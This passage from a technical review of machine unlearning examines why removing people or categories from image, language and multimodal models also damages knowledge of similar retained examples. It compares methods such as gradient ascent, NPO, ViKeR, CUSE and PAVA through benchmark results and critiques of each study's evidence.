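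These results do not isolate the effect of distance, because the retained couches also share a label with the deleted ones. Gradient ascent makes the answer "couch" less likely in general, which could harm predictions for every couch, however far its representation is from those of the deleted ones. Dolgova and Stich also sorted all the images by similarity and found larger gaps near the deleted couches, but many of the most similar images are probably couches too. The MNIST experiment is better evidence because the damaged digits have different labels from the removed one, although there are only nine other digits to compare.

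The figures also do not reproduce the predicted contrast between training examples and new inputs. Random labelling scored 11.4 points below the retrained model on retained couches but matched it on new ones. One likely reason for the match is that random labelling forgot too little. The model still recognised 73.2% of the deleted couches, and what it had learned from them would also have helped with new ones. Local Teacher Distillation, which forgot more, scored 6.6 points below the retrained model on new couches.

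The choice of neighbours mattered a great deal. A teacher trained on the nearest retained images recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same as the retrained model's 47.4%. A teacher trained on random retained images recognised 0.3%, and one trained on the most distant images recognised none. But closeness alone was not enough. When Dolgova and Stich skipped the teacher and used the labels of the 1,000 nearest images directly, the final model still recognised 67.1% of the deleted couches. A teacher that took the original model's representations as input did even worse, recognising 98.5%. Those representations still encode the deleted images, so a teacher has to take the images themselves as input.

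Deleting 90% of the couches was harder for most methods. Accuracy on the couches left in the training data was 98.8% after retraining, 32.4% after gradient ascent and 75.6% after Local Teacher Distillation. Other tests deleted half of a single category (oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads or sharks), and Local Teacher Distillation had the smallest overall gap to retraining in all of them. Within the affected category, it ranked first for oak trees, hamsters and sharks, and a close second for apples and roads.

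Dolgova and Stich also tested a different architecture, a small vision transformer, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. There, the damage sometimes spread well beyond images similar to the deleted ones. When they deleted 90% of the 9s, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on all retained images from 100% to 54.0% on average, and to 36.3% on the remaining 9s. The 9s still lost the most accuracy, but a method that protected only them would have missed much of the damage.

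Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed 5,000 images chosen at random from across the ten categories of CIFAR-10, so no single category was affected. For each removed image, they found the nearest retained image of the same category, which gave a test set of 4,575 images after removing duplicates. They then changed only the neurons that mattered more to the forgotten images than to the retained ones. In all eleven settings they tried, this did less damage to the nearest neighbours than choosing neurons by their importance to the forgotten images alone. This suggests that the damage occurs partly because the neighbours rely on the same neurons as the forgotten images.

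### Facts about people in language models

Evidence from text models is more relevant to removing a person, since the knowledge involved includes biographical facts. The most relevant measurement is in *What Should LLMs Forget*, by Xu, Qu and colleagues, which used RWKU, a benchmark for removing real, well-known people such as Stephen King from language models. They measured how far each retained example's representation was from the forget set and how much its ROUGE-L score fell after unlearning. Scores fell more for examples closer to the forget set.

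Xu and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely the forget set is spread in each direction. It separated forget examples from retained ones better than cosine or ordinary distance did. As the model was trained, the distances varied by less than 2.8% for 95% of retained examples, and the ranking from nearest to farthest stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Developers could therefore identify the vulnerable examples before unlearning begins, and Xu and colleagues use the ranking to show the model nearby retained examples more often. But their baseline is the original model rather than one retrained without the forget set, so some of the loss near the forget set could be a proper consequence of the removal.

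A second measurement comes from *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from databases of linked facts. A model might have to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize but still know that he was a physicist. Dahal and colleagues ranked the retained questions by their average cosine similarity to the forget questions and compared the top and bottom quarters after unlearning.

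| Retained questions | Average cosine similarity to forget questions | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Most similar quarter | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The gap is in the expected direction, and it is large for such a small difference in similarity. But both probabilities were measured after unlearning. If the model already assigned lower probabilities to the facts in the most similar quarter, some or all of the gap existed before unlearning.

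Dahal and colleagues add a mathematical argument that if unlearning moves the target's representation, then in any sufficiently smooth network it must also move every representation within a certain distance of the target's. This holds for far more than linear models, but it sets only a minimum movement for nearby representations. It does not limit how far distant ones can move, although Dahal and colleagues use it to argue that distant inputs are safe. A representation can also move without making the model's answer wrong.

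Their own method combines NPO with ordinary training on ten facts closely related to each target. On Mistral-7B, it raised the ROUGE-L score on retained facts to 0.839, compared with 0.717 for NPO alone. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.698 against NPO's 0.938, but NPO also forgot much less there. To check whether the choice of related facts mattered, they replaced 80% of them with facts about random entities, and the score on retained facts stayed about the same (0.894, compared with 0.882). This is weak evidence against the importance of neighbours, because the model in that test still gave almost all the answers it was supposed to forget, so there was little damage to protect against. The retained facts were also chosen to be unrelated to the targets, and only 1.6% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

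Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, covered a much wider range of distances. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B from which eight methods had removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using 352,961 questions about topics ranging from close to unrelated. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the removed topics, and with nearly all of them it recovered with distance. The accuracy curves were almost identical on three other model families, which suggests the pattern depends more on the unlearning method than on the model.

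Gradient difference was one of two methods that caused steep losses at every distance from the removed topics, though similarity may still have determined where the losses were largest. Rinberg and colleagues measured distance with a separate text-embedding model, so their result shows that damage follows similarity of meaning but does not establish that the unlearned model's own representations are responsible. Some loss close to the removed topics was presumably intended.

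### From linear models to photographs of people

The theorems concern models with fixed features, in which unlearning changes only the weights applied to them. In a multimodal model, unlearning can also change the layers that produce the representations, so the distances between representations may shift. The stable ranking in the language-model study is reassuring, but it comes from one method on text. An answer about a person is also a sequence of words, so a shift too small to change a classifier's decision could still change one word and, as a result, the words that follow.

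A version of the one-step calculation does hold in deep networks. For a small enough step of gradient ascent, the loss on a retained example changes by approximately

η × ⟨gradient of the retained example's loss, gradient of the target's loss⟩

Two examples interfere with each other if their gradients point in similar directions. Close representations make this more likely, but the gradients also depend on the question, the correct answer and the model's current errors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.990 between forget and retain gradients in one image classifier and 0.999 in another. Gradient ascent on such models would probably harm retained examples in general, not only the target's neighbours. The similarities were much lower after grokking, a late stage of training when some models begin to generalise long after fitting their training data.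 How much two examples interfere may therefore depend on how the model was trained as well as on what the examples have in common.

For people, it also matters where in the model similarity is measured. Two men who look alike may be close in the vision encoder but far apart in the layers that handle their biographies, while a married couple may be close only in the biographical layers. A single distance is unlikely to capture both kinds of similarity. The geometric view therefore fits the losses that Chen and colleagues measured for Biden and Johnson, whether they came from appearance or association. This makes the view harder to refute unless researchers choose the layer in advance.

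## The view that the training signal is badly aimed

A second explanation is that unlearning does damage because it suppresses too many words, even if similarity determines who is most affected. Gradient ascent's loss for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training lowers all of them, although only a few tokens reveal anything about the target. The rest are words like "this person was", which the model also needs to describe other people. If this explanation is right, the damage should reach people who look nothing like the target, and suppressing only the revealing words should prevent much of it.

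Cai and colleagues base the argument on the Copenhagen answer. Gradient ascent disrupted the model's predictions of the ordinary words in "This person was born in" but tended not to disrupt its predictions of "C" and "open", the first fragments of the city's name. The researchers checked each prediction after giving the model the correct answer up to that point, so someone who typed the start of the sentence might still get the birthplace. The ordinary words were probably affected more because answers in the forget set state different facts in similar phrases. Updates against "this person" therefore add up across the set, while few answers mention Copenhagen.

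*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) makes the same argument for text-only models. It divides each answer into unwanted words and general words, and applies the forgetting loss only to the unwanted words.

### A false name and two masks

Single Image Unlearning, from 2024, was an early attempt to choose better training answers for a multimodal model. To find out what LLaVA says about people it has never seen, Li and colleagues first showed it photographs of 190 private individuals, with their consent, and asked for each person's name. The model guessed common names such as John or Jason, or answered "a man" or "a woman", rather than saying "I don't know". A false name is therefore closer than a refusal to how a model would answer if it had never seen the target.

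With the false name alone, the model recognised the man in the picture both as Donald Trump and as the invented person. To prevent this, the made-up description denies that Trump is in the picture and gives him short black hair and a petite face. Text-only examples about his career keep the model from forgetting facts about him.

Two masks keep the target's name out of the KL penalty. After the words "The picture features President", the original LLaVA gives "Donald" a probability of 0.68 and "Trump" 0.31. One mask removes such positions from the penalty entirely, because the name's tokens have nearly all the probability there. The other removes only the name's tokens at positions where other words are also likely, such as the one after "features".

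The masks mainly improved forgetting. With both masks, the model failed to identify Trump in 99.0% of tests on new pictures and questions, compared with 92.0% without the position mask and 94.3% without the name mask. Scores on a general picture benchmark stayed between 27.7 and 29.4 in all three versions, a range within the variation between runs. Single Image Unlearning damages the model much less than gradient ascent does. When Li and colleagues removed 20 concepts at once, gradient ascent left a model that answered everything with "image image image", with or without a KL penalty, while Single Image Unlearning still produced fluent and varied answers. But in the group photographs described earlier, the model lost more than a third of its correct identifications of other people, despite the method's more careful wording.

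### How ViKeR estimates a stranger's answer

ViKeR, Cai and colleagues' method, estimates token by token how a model that does not know the target would answer. It needs the forget set and a few reference images, but no retain set. The reference images are photographs of celebrities who are not among the targets. ViKeR pairs each one with a question about the target, supplies the correct answer up to token i, and records the original model's probabilities for the next token. It then averages them over the k images:

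mᵢ(v) = (1/k) × Σⱼ p₀(v | Jⱼ, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here v is a possible token, Jⱼ is the j-th reference image, x is the question and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ is the answer so far. When Cai and colleagues averaged over nine celebrities for the Copenhagen question, the result still strongly favoured "person", "was" and "born" in the right places, but no longer favoured the city.

ViKeR adds a term to gradient ascent that pulls the model towards this average:

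−L(F) + λ × average over F of Σᵢ KL(mᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the current model's distribution for token i when it sees the target's own picture, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

Cai and colleagues call a token normal if mᵢ gives it a probability close to 1. They call it key if mᵢ has high entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H(mᵢ) = −Σᵥ mᵢ(v) log mᵢ(v)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. In "Copenhagen", "C" and "open" are key tokens, but "hagen" is a normal one because hardly anything else can follow "Copen". Some tokens are neither. For example, if the model confidently gave every stranger the same wrong profession, entropy would be low at that position, but the true profession would not be a normal token. The two labels serve only to analyse the method, and the loss uses the whole distribution.

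Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, also use entropy to find the informative words, but in text models and without strangers' photographs. They calculate it from the model's predictions on the forget answer itself. Their method separated informative words from structural ones better than the six other weightings they compared. But it may miss a birthplace that the model has thoroughly memorised, because the model may predict the city as confidently as the word "in". Strangers' photographs avoid this problem, since the model has no reason to link them to the target's city.

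### What the extra term does to each word

The effect on each token follows from the gradient. At token i, the gradient of the gradient-ascent term is ∇log pᵢ(yᵢ). The average mᵢ stays fixed during training, so the gradient of the KL term is −Σᵥ mᵢ(v) ∇log pᵢ(v). Together they give

Σᵥ [1(v = yᵢ) − λmᵢ(v)] ∇log pᵢ(v)

where 1(v = yᵢ) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive bracket makes a token less likely and a negative one makes it more likely.

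Suppose λ is 0.5. For the word "in", mᵢ is close to 1, so the bracket is about 0.5 and the word receives about half the push of plain gradient ascent. If the strangers' average gives "C" a probability of 0.1, its bracket is 0.95 and it receives almost the full push. If the average gives another city's first fragment a probability of 0.2, that fragment's bracket is −0.1, so training makes it more likely and the model learns to name other plausible cities.

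When λ is below 1, the loss still pushes down the probability of ordinary words, though more weakly, and their part of it, (1 − λ) log pᵢ(yᵢ), still has no lower bound. Cai and colleagues set λ to 0.05 when they removed 10% of the people, which leaves ordinary words with 95% of the original push. Surprisingly, even this small change helps, possibly because gradient ascent speeds up as it goes. The gradient on a word the model is sure of starts near zero and grows as the word becomes less likely, so a slightly weaker push could delay the breakdown.

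### Removing 10% and 15% of the people

Cai and colleagues tested ViKeR on the picture questions of MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-7B, using three runs per method. They scored fluency with a separate classifier that gives the probability that an answer is clean language rather than gibberish. The accuracy to aim for on the targets is 25.2% in the 10% test and 28.0% in the 15% test. Before unlearning, ROUGE-L on the retained people was 49.7 and 50.0, respectively.

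| Method | Share removed | Accuracy on targets | ROUGE-L on retained people | Fluency on retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 25.3% | 20.6 | 81.3 |
| NPO | 10% | 30.8% | 29.7 | 89.9 |
| Refusal training | 10% | 36.9% | 5.7 | 91.7 |
| ViKeR | 10% | 30.4% | 32.4 | 94.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 15% | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 15% | 7.1% | 11.3 | 51.4 |
| Refusal training | 15% | 34.7% | 5.2 | 93.6 |
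| ViKeR | 15% | 32.0% | 52.7 | 94.6 |

At 10%, ViKeR is only slightly ahead of NPO, and its score on the retained people is still about a third lower than before unlearning. The gradient-ascent and NPO models both replied in broken Korean to an English question about a retained person's hobby. At 15%, the gradient-ascent model collapsed. When asked which city a target lived in, it wrote "often" over and over. Its accuracy was zero because it could no longer choose an answer, so the score can't show whether it had forgotten the person.

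Removing 15% of the people does not always cause such a collapse. When Liu and colleagues tested gradient ascent at 15% on the same type of model, ROUGE-L on the retained people fell only from 0.585 to 0.460. *CUSE*, which used different training choices, reports 0.457. The collapse therefore reflects how strongly Cai and colleagues trained the model to forget, as well as how many people they removed. ViKeR's lead at 15% is partly due to comparison with an unusually bad result.

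ViKeR's own score at 15% should also be interpreted cautiously, because it rose from 50.0 before unlearning to 52.7 after. On real celebrities, the score rose from 22.6 to 33.2. Unlearning gave the model no new facts about these people, so the gain probably comes from phrasing closer to the reference answers. Some of the apparent retention may also come from this closer phrasing.

The outcome also depended heavily on λ, which Cai and colleagues chose separately for each test. At 15% removal, a λ of 0.1 led to the same collapse as gradient ascent. The retained score was 34.8 with a λ of 0.3 and 52.7 with 0.5, the value used for the table. At 0.9 it was 53.6, but accuracy on the targets rose to 42.0%. ViKeR retained more at 15% than at 10% because its λ was ten times as high. NPO and refusal training kept a single setting of their main parameter, so some of ViKeR's advantage may come from tuning.

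### Taking the method apart

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, gives the best evidence that the choice of words matters. In one version, Cai and colleagues replaced the strangers' average with the original model's predictions for the target's own picture. A model that has memorised the answers gives each token in them, including the city, a probability close to 1. The bracket is then about 1 − λ for both "Copenhagen" and "in", so this version is close to gradient ascent weakened equally on every token.

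At 15%, merely softening the push led to the same collapse as gradient ascent. The model avoided collapse only when the push was weaker on ordinary words than on revealing ones. At 10%, however, the softened version scored 28.2 on the retained people, compared with 20.6 for gradient ascent and 32.4 for full ViKeR. Almost two-thirds of ViKeR's improvement over gradient ascent therefore came without any information about which words were revealing.

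Removing the gradient-ascent term instead and training only towards the strangers' average left accuracy on the targets at about 45% in both tests. The retained score at 10% was 41.8, the highest in that comparison, but this was not an advantage because the model had not forgotten enough. The number of reference images mattered less. The retained score at 15% varied widely between runs with a single image, but the results were stable with five or more.

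### Fluent answers about the wrong person

ViKeR did much worse on CLEAR, where Cai and colleagues asked the model to name the person in a picture and counted any answer containing the name as correct. After unlearning 10% of the authors, the ViKeR model correctly named only 4.21% of the retained authors, compared with 0.80% for NPO, 0.65% for refusal training and 0% for gradient ascent. Cai and colleagues do not give the rate before unlearning, so the size of the loss is unclear.

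The model remained fluent, scoring 93.4 on retained people, and it answered 76.6% of questions about real authors correctly, compared with 50.6% after gradient ascent. Unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of identities without damaging its language. The NPO model was just as fluent, but in the published examples it gave the name Adetoun Davis both to a woman it was meant to forget and to a man it was meant to remember.

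This is a serious difficulty for the idea that ordinary words are the main problem. Protecting "this person is" keeps an answer readable, but the retained person's name is a revealing word, and nothing in ViKeR's loss refers to it. For CLEAR, Cai and colleagues set λ to 10, although their description of the method gives a range of 0 to 1. At that value, the bracket for a normal token is −9, so training strengthens ordinary words, but recognition of the retained authors remained poor.

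### Celebrities, pets and textures as reference images

Besides celebrities, Cai and colleagues also tried reference images of cats and dogs, real-world scenes, textures, people from the retain set and people from the forget set. The table gives ROUGE-L on the retained people, with the reported spread over three runs.

| Reference images | 15% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 52.7 ± 1.8 | 32.4 ± 1.4 |
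| Textures | 50.4 ± 2.5 | 34.2 ± 1.5 |
| Scenes | 50.3 ± 2.6 | 35.0 ± 1.5 |
| People from the forget set | 49.7 ± 1.8 | 33.8 ± 2.3 |
| Pets | 45.9 ± 2.6 | 30.5 ± 1.4 |
| Retained people | 45.8 ± 1.3 |32.6 ± 1.4 |

At 15%, pets and retained people scored about 7 points below celebrities, much more than the reported spread, while fluency hardly depended on the images. At 10%, the differences were small relative to the spread and the order changed, with scenes first and celebrities second to last.

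In this experiment, Cai and colleagues used the pets only as inputs for estimating how the model should answer questions about the targets. They did not test whether the model could still recognise cats or dogs afterwards, so the result does not show that unlearning a person made it forget animals.

They suggest that predictions based on pets and retained people may contain human-like or task-related information, which unlearning then suppresses. This is a conjecture, and some of their own evidence counts against it. Images of celebrities contain more human-like information than images of cats, yet they gave the highest retention at 15%. The KL term also makes predictions based on the reference images more likely, not less. For retained people, another explanation is that the model learns to attach their facts to the targets' faces and so confuses whose facts they are. No experiment has tested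 this either, and it would not explain the results for pets.

Using strangers also creates a more general problem. A retrained model could not name the target, but it could still describe her as a woman with grey hair. If the reference images show both men and women, the average prediction across them is split between "he" and "she", and ViKeR treats the pronoun as a key token. The method may therefore suppress some details that are visible in the picture. Local Teacher Distillation also replaces bad training targets, but it estimates the new ones from retained examples close to the target.

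### Choosing the words is only part of the problem

Work on text models has tested whether a perfect choice of words would be enough. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, removed 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from a small Llama model. In some runs, they used labels that marked exactly which words held the facts to forget. They combined these labels either with gradient ascent or with a bounded loss

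p^β × log p

where p is the probability of the word. This loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), so training stops pushing a word down once it is unlikely enough.

A language model scored the answers, including answers to rephrased questions. In the table, forgetting is the percentage fall in that score for the removed authors, and damage is the percentage fall for the retained authors.

| Words suppressed | Loss | Forgetting | Damage |
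|---|---|---|---|
| All words | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Correctly labelled words | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| Correctly labelled words | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 |

Gradient ascent with perfect labels did no better overall than a bounded loss applied to every word. Combining perfect labels with a bounded loss did far better than either alone. These are single runs on one small model, but the differences are large. They suggest that ViKeR, which adds a correction to an unbounded loss, solves only part of the problem.

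Yüce and colleagues also propose a way to find the revealing words without labels. They define a word as specific to the target if some setting of the model's weights can suppress it while still fitting the retained data almost as well as possible. "Copenhagen" in one person's biography would pass this test, unlike "was". Testing each word would require its own full training run, so they train a simple scorer alongside the model. Given one revealing and one ordinary word from the same answer, the scorer ranks the revealing word higher about 75% of the time, compared with 67% to 68% for entropy. Using these scores in a slightly modified bounded loss gave a forgetting score of 84.4 and a damage score of 6.3.

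*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using such scores in text models. Hard selection applies the forgetting loss only to words above a threshold, while soft weighting applies it to every word but gives the important ones more weight.

### Learning from the model's own answers

*CUSE* applies soft weighting to multimodal models and changes what the model learns to output instead. At each step, the current model generates an answer to a question about a target. The method then builds a counterfactual input. For a picture question, it substitutes a portrait of someone else with the same visible attributes, and for a text question, it replaces the target's name. Matching the attributes should avoid ViKeR's difficulty with "he" and "she".

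A frozen copy of the original model then compares the probability of each word under the two inputs:

Δₜ = log p₀(yₜ | real input) − log p₀(yₜ | counterfactual input)

A large positive value means the word depends on who the person is. In the preliminary analysis, only about 20% of the words were highly sensitive to the person's identity. The method scales positive values to a score aₜ between 0 and 1, gives each word the weight 1 + 2aₜ, and then rescales the weights so they average 1. The most revealing word therefore counts at most three times as much as an ordinary one.

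The same frozen model supplies the replacement answer, acting as a teacher with an added instruction not to disclose or confirm anything about the target. The current model, the student, writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every word of it. This is self-distillation, since teacher and student start as the same model. A second branch does the same for the retain set, where the teacher is told to answer accurately and not refuse unnecessarily. Ordinary words are much safer under this loss, because the teacher also writes normal sentences.

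On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the retained people in MLLMU-Bench lost very little.

| Share removed | Retained accuracy: before | Gradient ascent | *CUSE* | Retained ROUGE-L: before | Gradient ascent | *CUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.7% | 37.4% | 60.5% | 0.584 | 0.356 | 0.554 |
| 10% | 60.9% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 0.587 | 0.360 | 0.585 |
| 15% | 61.1% | 43.6% | 60.7% | 0.585 | 0.457 | 0.584 |

The results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B were similar, with retained accuracy falling from 68.3% to 66.2% after the removal of 5%. The comparison does not include ViKeR, and *CUSE* has the advantage of training on the retain set. The comparison also averages over all retained people, so a heavy loss among a few who resemble a target could go unnoticed.

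The forgetting is less convincing. Accuracy on the targets fell to between 11% and 14% on LLaVA, well below the roughly 25% that a clean removal should leave. This is consistent with a teacher instructed to withhold the answer, and it suggests that the model has learned to avoid the correct option or to decline to choose.

In the ablations, the word weights contributed little to retention. With equal weights for all words, ROUGE-L on the retained people at 5% removal was 0.548, compared with 0.554 for the full method, and accuracy was 59.7% instead of 60.5%. The weights mostly affected accuracy on the targets, which was 24.0% without them and 11.2% with them. Replacing the model's own answers with fixed ones left accuracy on the targets at 57.0%, almost where it started, but retained accuracy was still 60.3%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on the retain set and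 giving the model a sensible answer to imitate, and much less from identifying which words reveal the target.

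## The view that the wrong part of the network is changed

In *CUSE*, the retain set provided most of the protection against collateral forgetting, but a provider may no longer have one when a deletion request arrives, and keeping one means keeping other people's personal data. Ko and colleagues instead try to limit the forgetting by choosing which weights to change. Gradient ascent and NPO usually change every layer of the decoder. If only some of those layers hold facts about people, changing the others does harm without removing any of those facts. On this view, researchers should locate a model's knowledge of identities before editing the model.

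Each decoder layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from the picture to the end of the question. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms each token's representation separately. Earlier work on text models had linked fact recall mainly to the feed-forward parts. Ko and colleagues used three tests to see whether the same holds for people in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

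### Tracing, transplanting and comparing weights

Causal tracing identifies the parts that carry a piece of information while the model is answering. It takes three runs of the same question, such as "Where does this person live?" The clean run uses the right photograph. The corrupted run uses a photograph of someone else, so the model loses the answer. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that one component gets back the activations (its internal outputs) from the clean run. If S is the log-probability of the full correct answer, the component's indirect effect is

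S(restored) − S(corrupted)

Suppose the correct city has a log-probability of −1 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −2 in the restored run. The indirect effect is then 4, so restoring this one component recovers most of the 5 points lost.

The effect of the feed-forward parts peaked at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for a face, and at the name's tokens in layers 0 to 5 for a name. Attention mattered most in later layers, at the last token before the answer, where the model seems to gather what it has retrieved.

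A component can matter to an answer by passing information along without storing any, so Ko and colleagues ran a second test, weight transplant. They took a model that had never learned about the invented people, copied in weights from its fine-tuned version, starting at layer 0 and adding one layer at a time, and measured how much S rose. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced about 80% of the rise that came from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of weights partly duplicate each other. Layers 8 to 15 added the most, and they overlap the band where faces take effect.

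The transplant compares only parts of the decoder, so it gives no estimate of how much a vision encoder might store. The result may also depend on how the model learned the people. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of LLaVA on the invented people of MLLMU-Bench, changing only the decoder's attention matrices. The model's representations of identity questions still clustered by person. Because only the attention matrices changed, whatever the model learned about these people must lie in them. Knowledge of real celebrities, which a model picks up from many sources during its original training, may be distributed differently. Ko and colleagues themselves expect it to be less sharply localised. In tests on IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark for unlearning individuals, no single pathway held a whole identity.

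The third test, Fisher overlap, estimates whether changing a part of the network for one purpose will disturb another. For each photograph, it uses two sets of questions. Identity questions need stored facts ("Where does this person live?"), while visual questions need only the picture ("What color is this person's hair?"). For a set c, the importance of the weight θⱼ is

Fⱼ(c) = average over the questions in c of (∂S/∂θⱼ)²

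where ∂S/∂θⱼ is the rate at which the score changes as the weight changes. The overlap within a module is the cosine between the two lists of importances:

overlap = cos(F(identity), F(visual))

All the importances are zero or positive, so the overlap lies between 0 and 1. In a module with two weights, importances of (4, 1) for identity and (1, 4) for visible features give an overlap of 8/17, or 0.47. If the importances for visible features were (8, 2), the overlap would be 1.

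Overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the decoder's attention, and lowest in the feed-forward parts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same low overlap in its feed-forward parts. Ko and colleagues conclude that these parts are the safest place to remove an identity.

However, the test compares a person's identity with their visible attributes, so it bears on damage to perception and only indirectly on the forgetting of other people. A direct test would compare identity questions about one person with those about another. The layers involved probably overlap heavily, because when Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on four separate groups of 25 people, three groups gave exactly the same top seven layers as the targets and the fourth differed by one layer. A provider therefore need not search again for each request, but facts about the targets also pass through the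 same layers as facts about everyone else. Editing only those layers may preserve the model's ability to recognise hair colour, but it cannot by itself separate one person from another.

### PAVA and its anchor

PAVA (Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring), which Ko and colleagues published in August 2026, turns these findings into an unlearning method. It ranks the decoder's feed-forward parts by their indirect effect on picture questions, leaves out the first two layers and selects a quarter of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 7 to 13. LoRA adapters change the selected parts, and everything else stays fixed. The loss is

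NPO(F) + λL(V)

where V, the anchor, pairs the targets' own photographs with questions about hair, clothing and background. The correct answers in V are the ones the model gave before unlearning, so nobody has to write them. The weight λ sets the strength of the anchor. No retained person appears anywhere in the loss.

The table gives the share of picture questions answered correctly, as judged by a language model, after 25 people from MLLMU-Bench were unlearned. The last three methods also use retained examples, either for training or to choose neurons.

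| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: targets | Retained people | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: targets | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 72.0% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0% | 51.8% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| NPO | 54.0% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| PAVA | 46.0% | 63.5% | 36.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradient difference | 44.0% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 87.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.0% | 67.6% | 72.0% | 83.7% |
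| MANU | 50.0% | 62.9% | 46.0% | 45.7% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA produced more forgetting than any other method and still damaged the model's knowledge of the retained people slightly less than NPO did. On LLaVA, gradient difference was slightly better than PAVA at both forgetting the targets and preserving knowledge of the retained people. The target scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions, so the 2-point gap between the two methods on LLaVA would be a single answer. Each figure comes from one run.

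On a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO, PAVA and gradient difference happened to produce equal forgetting, which makes their side effects easier to compare. All three reduced correct answers about the targets from 80% to 62%. Correct answers about retained people started at 82.7% and ended at 62.1% for NPO, 75.1% for PAVA and 84.2% for gradient difference. PAVA avoided almost two-thirds of NPO's damage, while gradient difference, which uses a retain set, avoided all of it. PAVA was also less effective with more targets. With 50 people to remove from Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced correct answers about them only from 89% to 73%, while gradient difference reached 66% without harming answers about retained people.

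An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL separates the effect of the selected layers from that of the anchor. Applying NPO only to the selected layers, instead of the whole decoder, reduced correct answers about the targets from 60.0% to 50.0% and raised those about retained people from 73.5% to 76.8%, a small gain. Adding the anchor then reduced correct answers about the targets to 36.0%, but also lowered those about retained people by about 2 points.

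Ko and colleagues also applied the same loss, without the anchor, to other parts of the decoder.

| Part of Qwen2.5-VL changed | Targets | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, highest indirect effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Feed-forward, middle-ranked | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Feed-forward, lowest-ranked | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Feed-forward, random layers | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, where its effect peaks | 74.0% | 76.5% |

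The choice clearly matters, but the collapse in the third and fourth rows is hard to interpret. If layers with little indirect effect hold few facts about people, changing them should leave those facts mostly intact. Perhaps every answer depends on basic processing in these layers, and the update was too strong for them. A weaker update might have produced less forgetting and far less damage, so a fair ranking would compare all five at the same level of forgetting. The table also omits the vision encoder, which Ko and colleagues rule out because of its Fisher overlap, without trying to edit it.

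Using different depths for names and faces helped when LLaVA had to forget text answers first and picture answers afterwards. Correct text answers about retained people fell from 36% to 18% when NPO changed the whole decoder in both steps, but to 34% when each step changed only the layers for its own kind of question. With the layer-specific changes, the model also forgot much more in response to pictures.

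The anchor also helped the model retain knowledge of other people in this test. Accuracy on picture questions about the targets ended at 38% with or without the anchor, but accuracy on those about retained people was 59% with it and 49% without. Questions about one person's hair and clothing evidently help preserve facts about someone else, possibly because they keep the decoder's general handling of portraits stable. Gradient difference did worst in a separate test of visible features in the targets' own photographs. It had trained on a retain set, but examples about other people do not teach a model to keep describing the person it is forgetting.

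### Selecting single weights and neurons

Whole layers are a coarse unit if everyone's facts share them. *MMUnlearner* makes the choice for each weight, and its aim is narrower than PAVA's. It tries to break the link between a face and a biography but keep the biography available to anyone who types the name. It uses the same squared gradients as Fisher overlap, calculated on two sets. T holds the picture questions about the targets. P holds everything to preserve, which means text questions about the targets and both kinds of question about retained people. The method lets gradient ascent change the weight θⱼ only if

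Fⱼ(T) / Fⱼ(P) ≥ 1

so only weights that matter at least as much to the targets' pictures as to everything in P move towards forgetting. Ordinary training on the retain set can change any weight. Unlike PAVA's Fisher test, this rule compares the targets with other people directly.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiple-choice accuracy on pictures of the targets fell from 45.8% to 31.2%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on retained people fell only from 45.2% to 44.2%. Gradient difference reduced accuracy on retained people by a similar amount but left accuracy on the targets at 40.0%. The benefit was less clear when Lee and colleagues ran the method on Qwen3-VL-8B, where accuracy fell from 68.0% to 48.0% on the targets and from 69.0% to 60.0% on retained people.

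The creators of MLLMU-Bench took a harsher approach. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, switch off whole neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, in both the vision encoder and the language model. Their method, MANU, gives each neuron n the score

I(F, n) / I(R, n)

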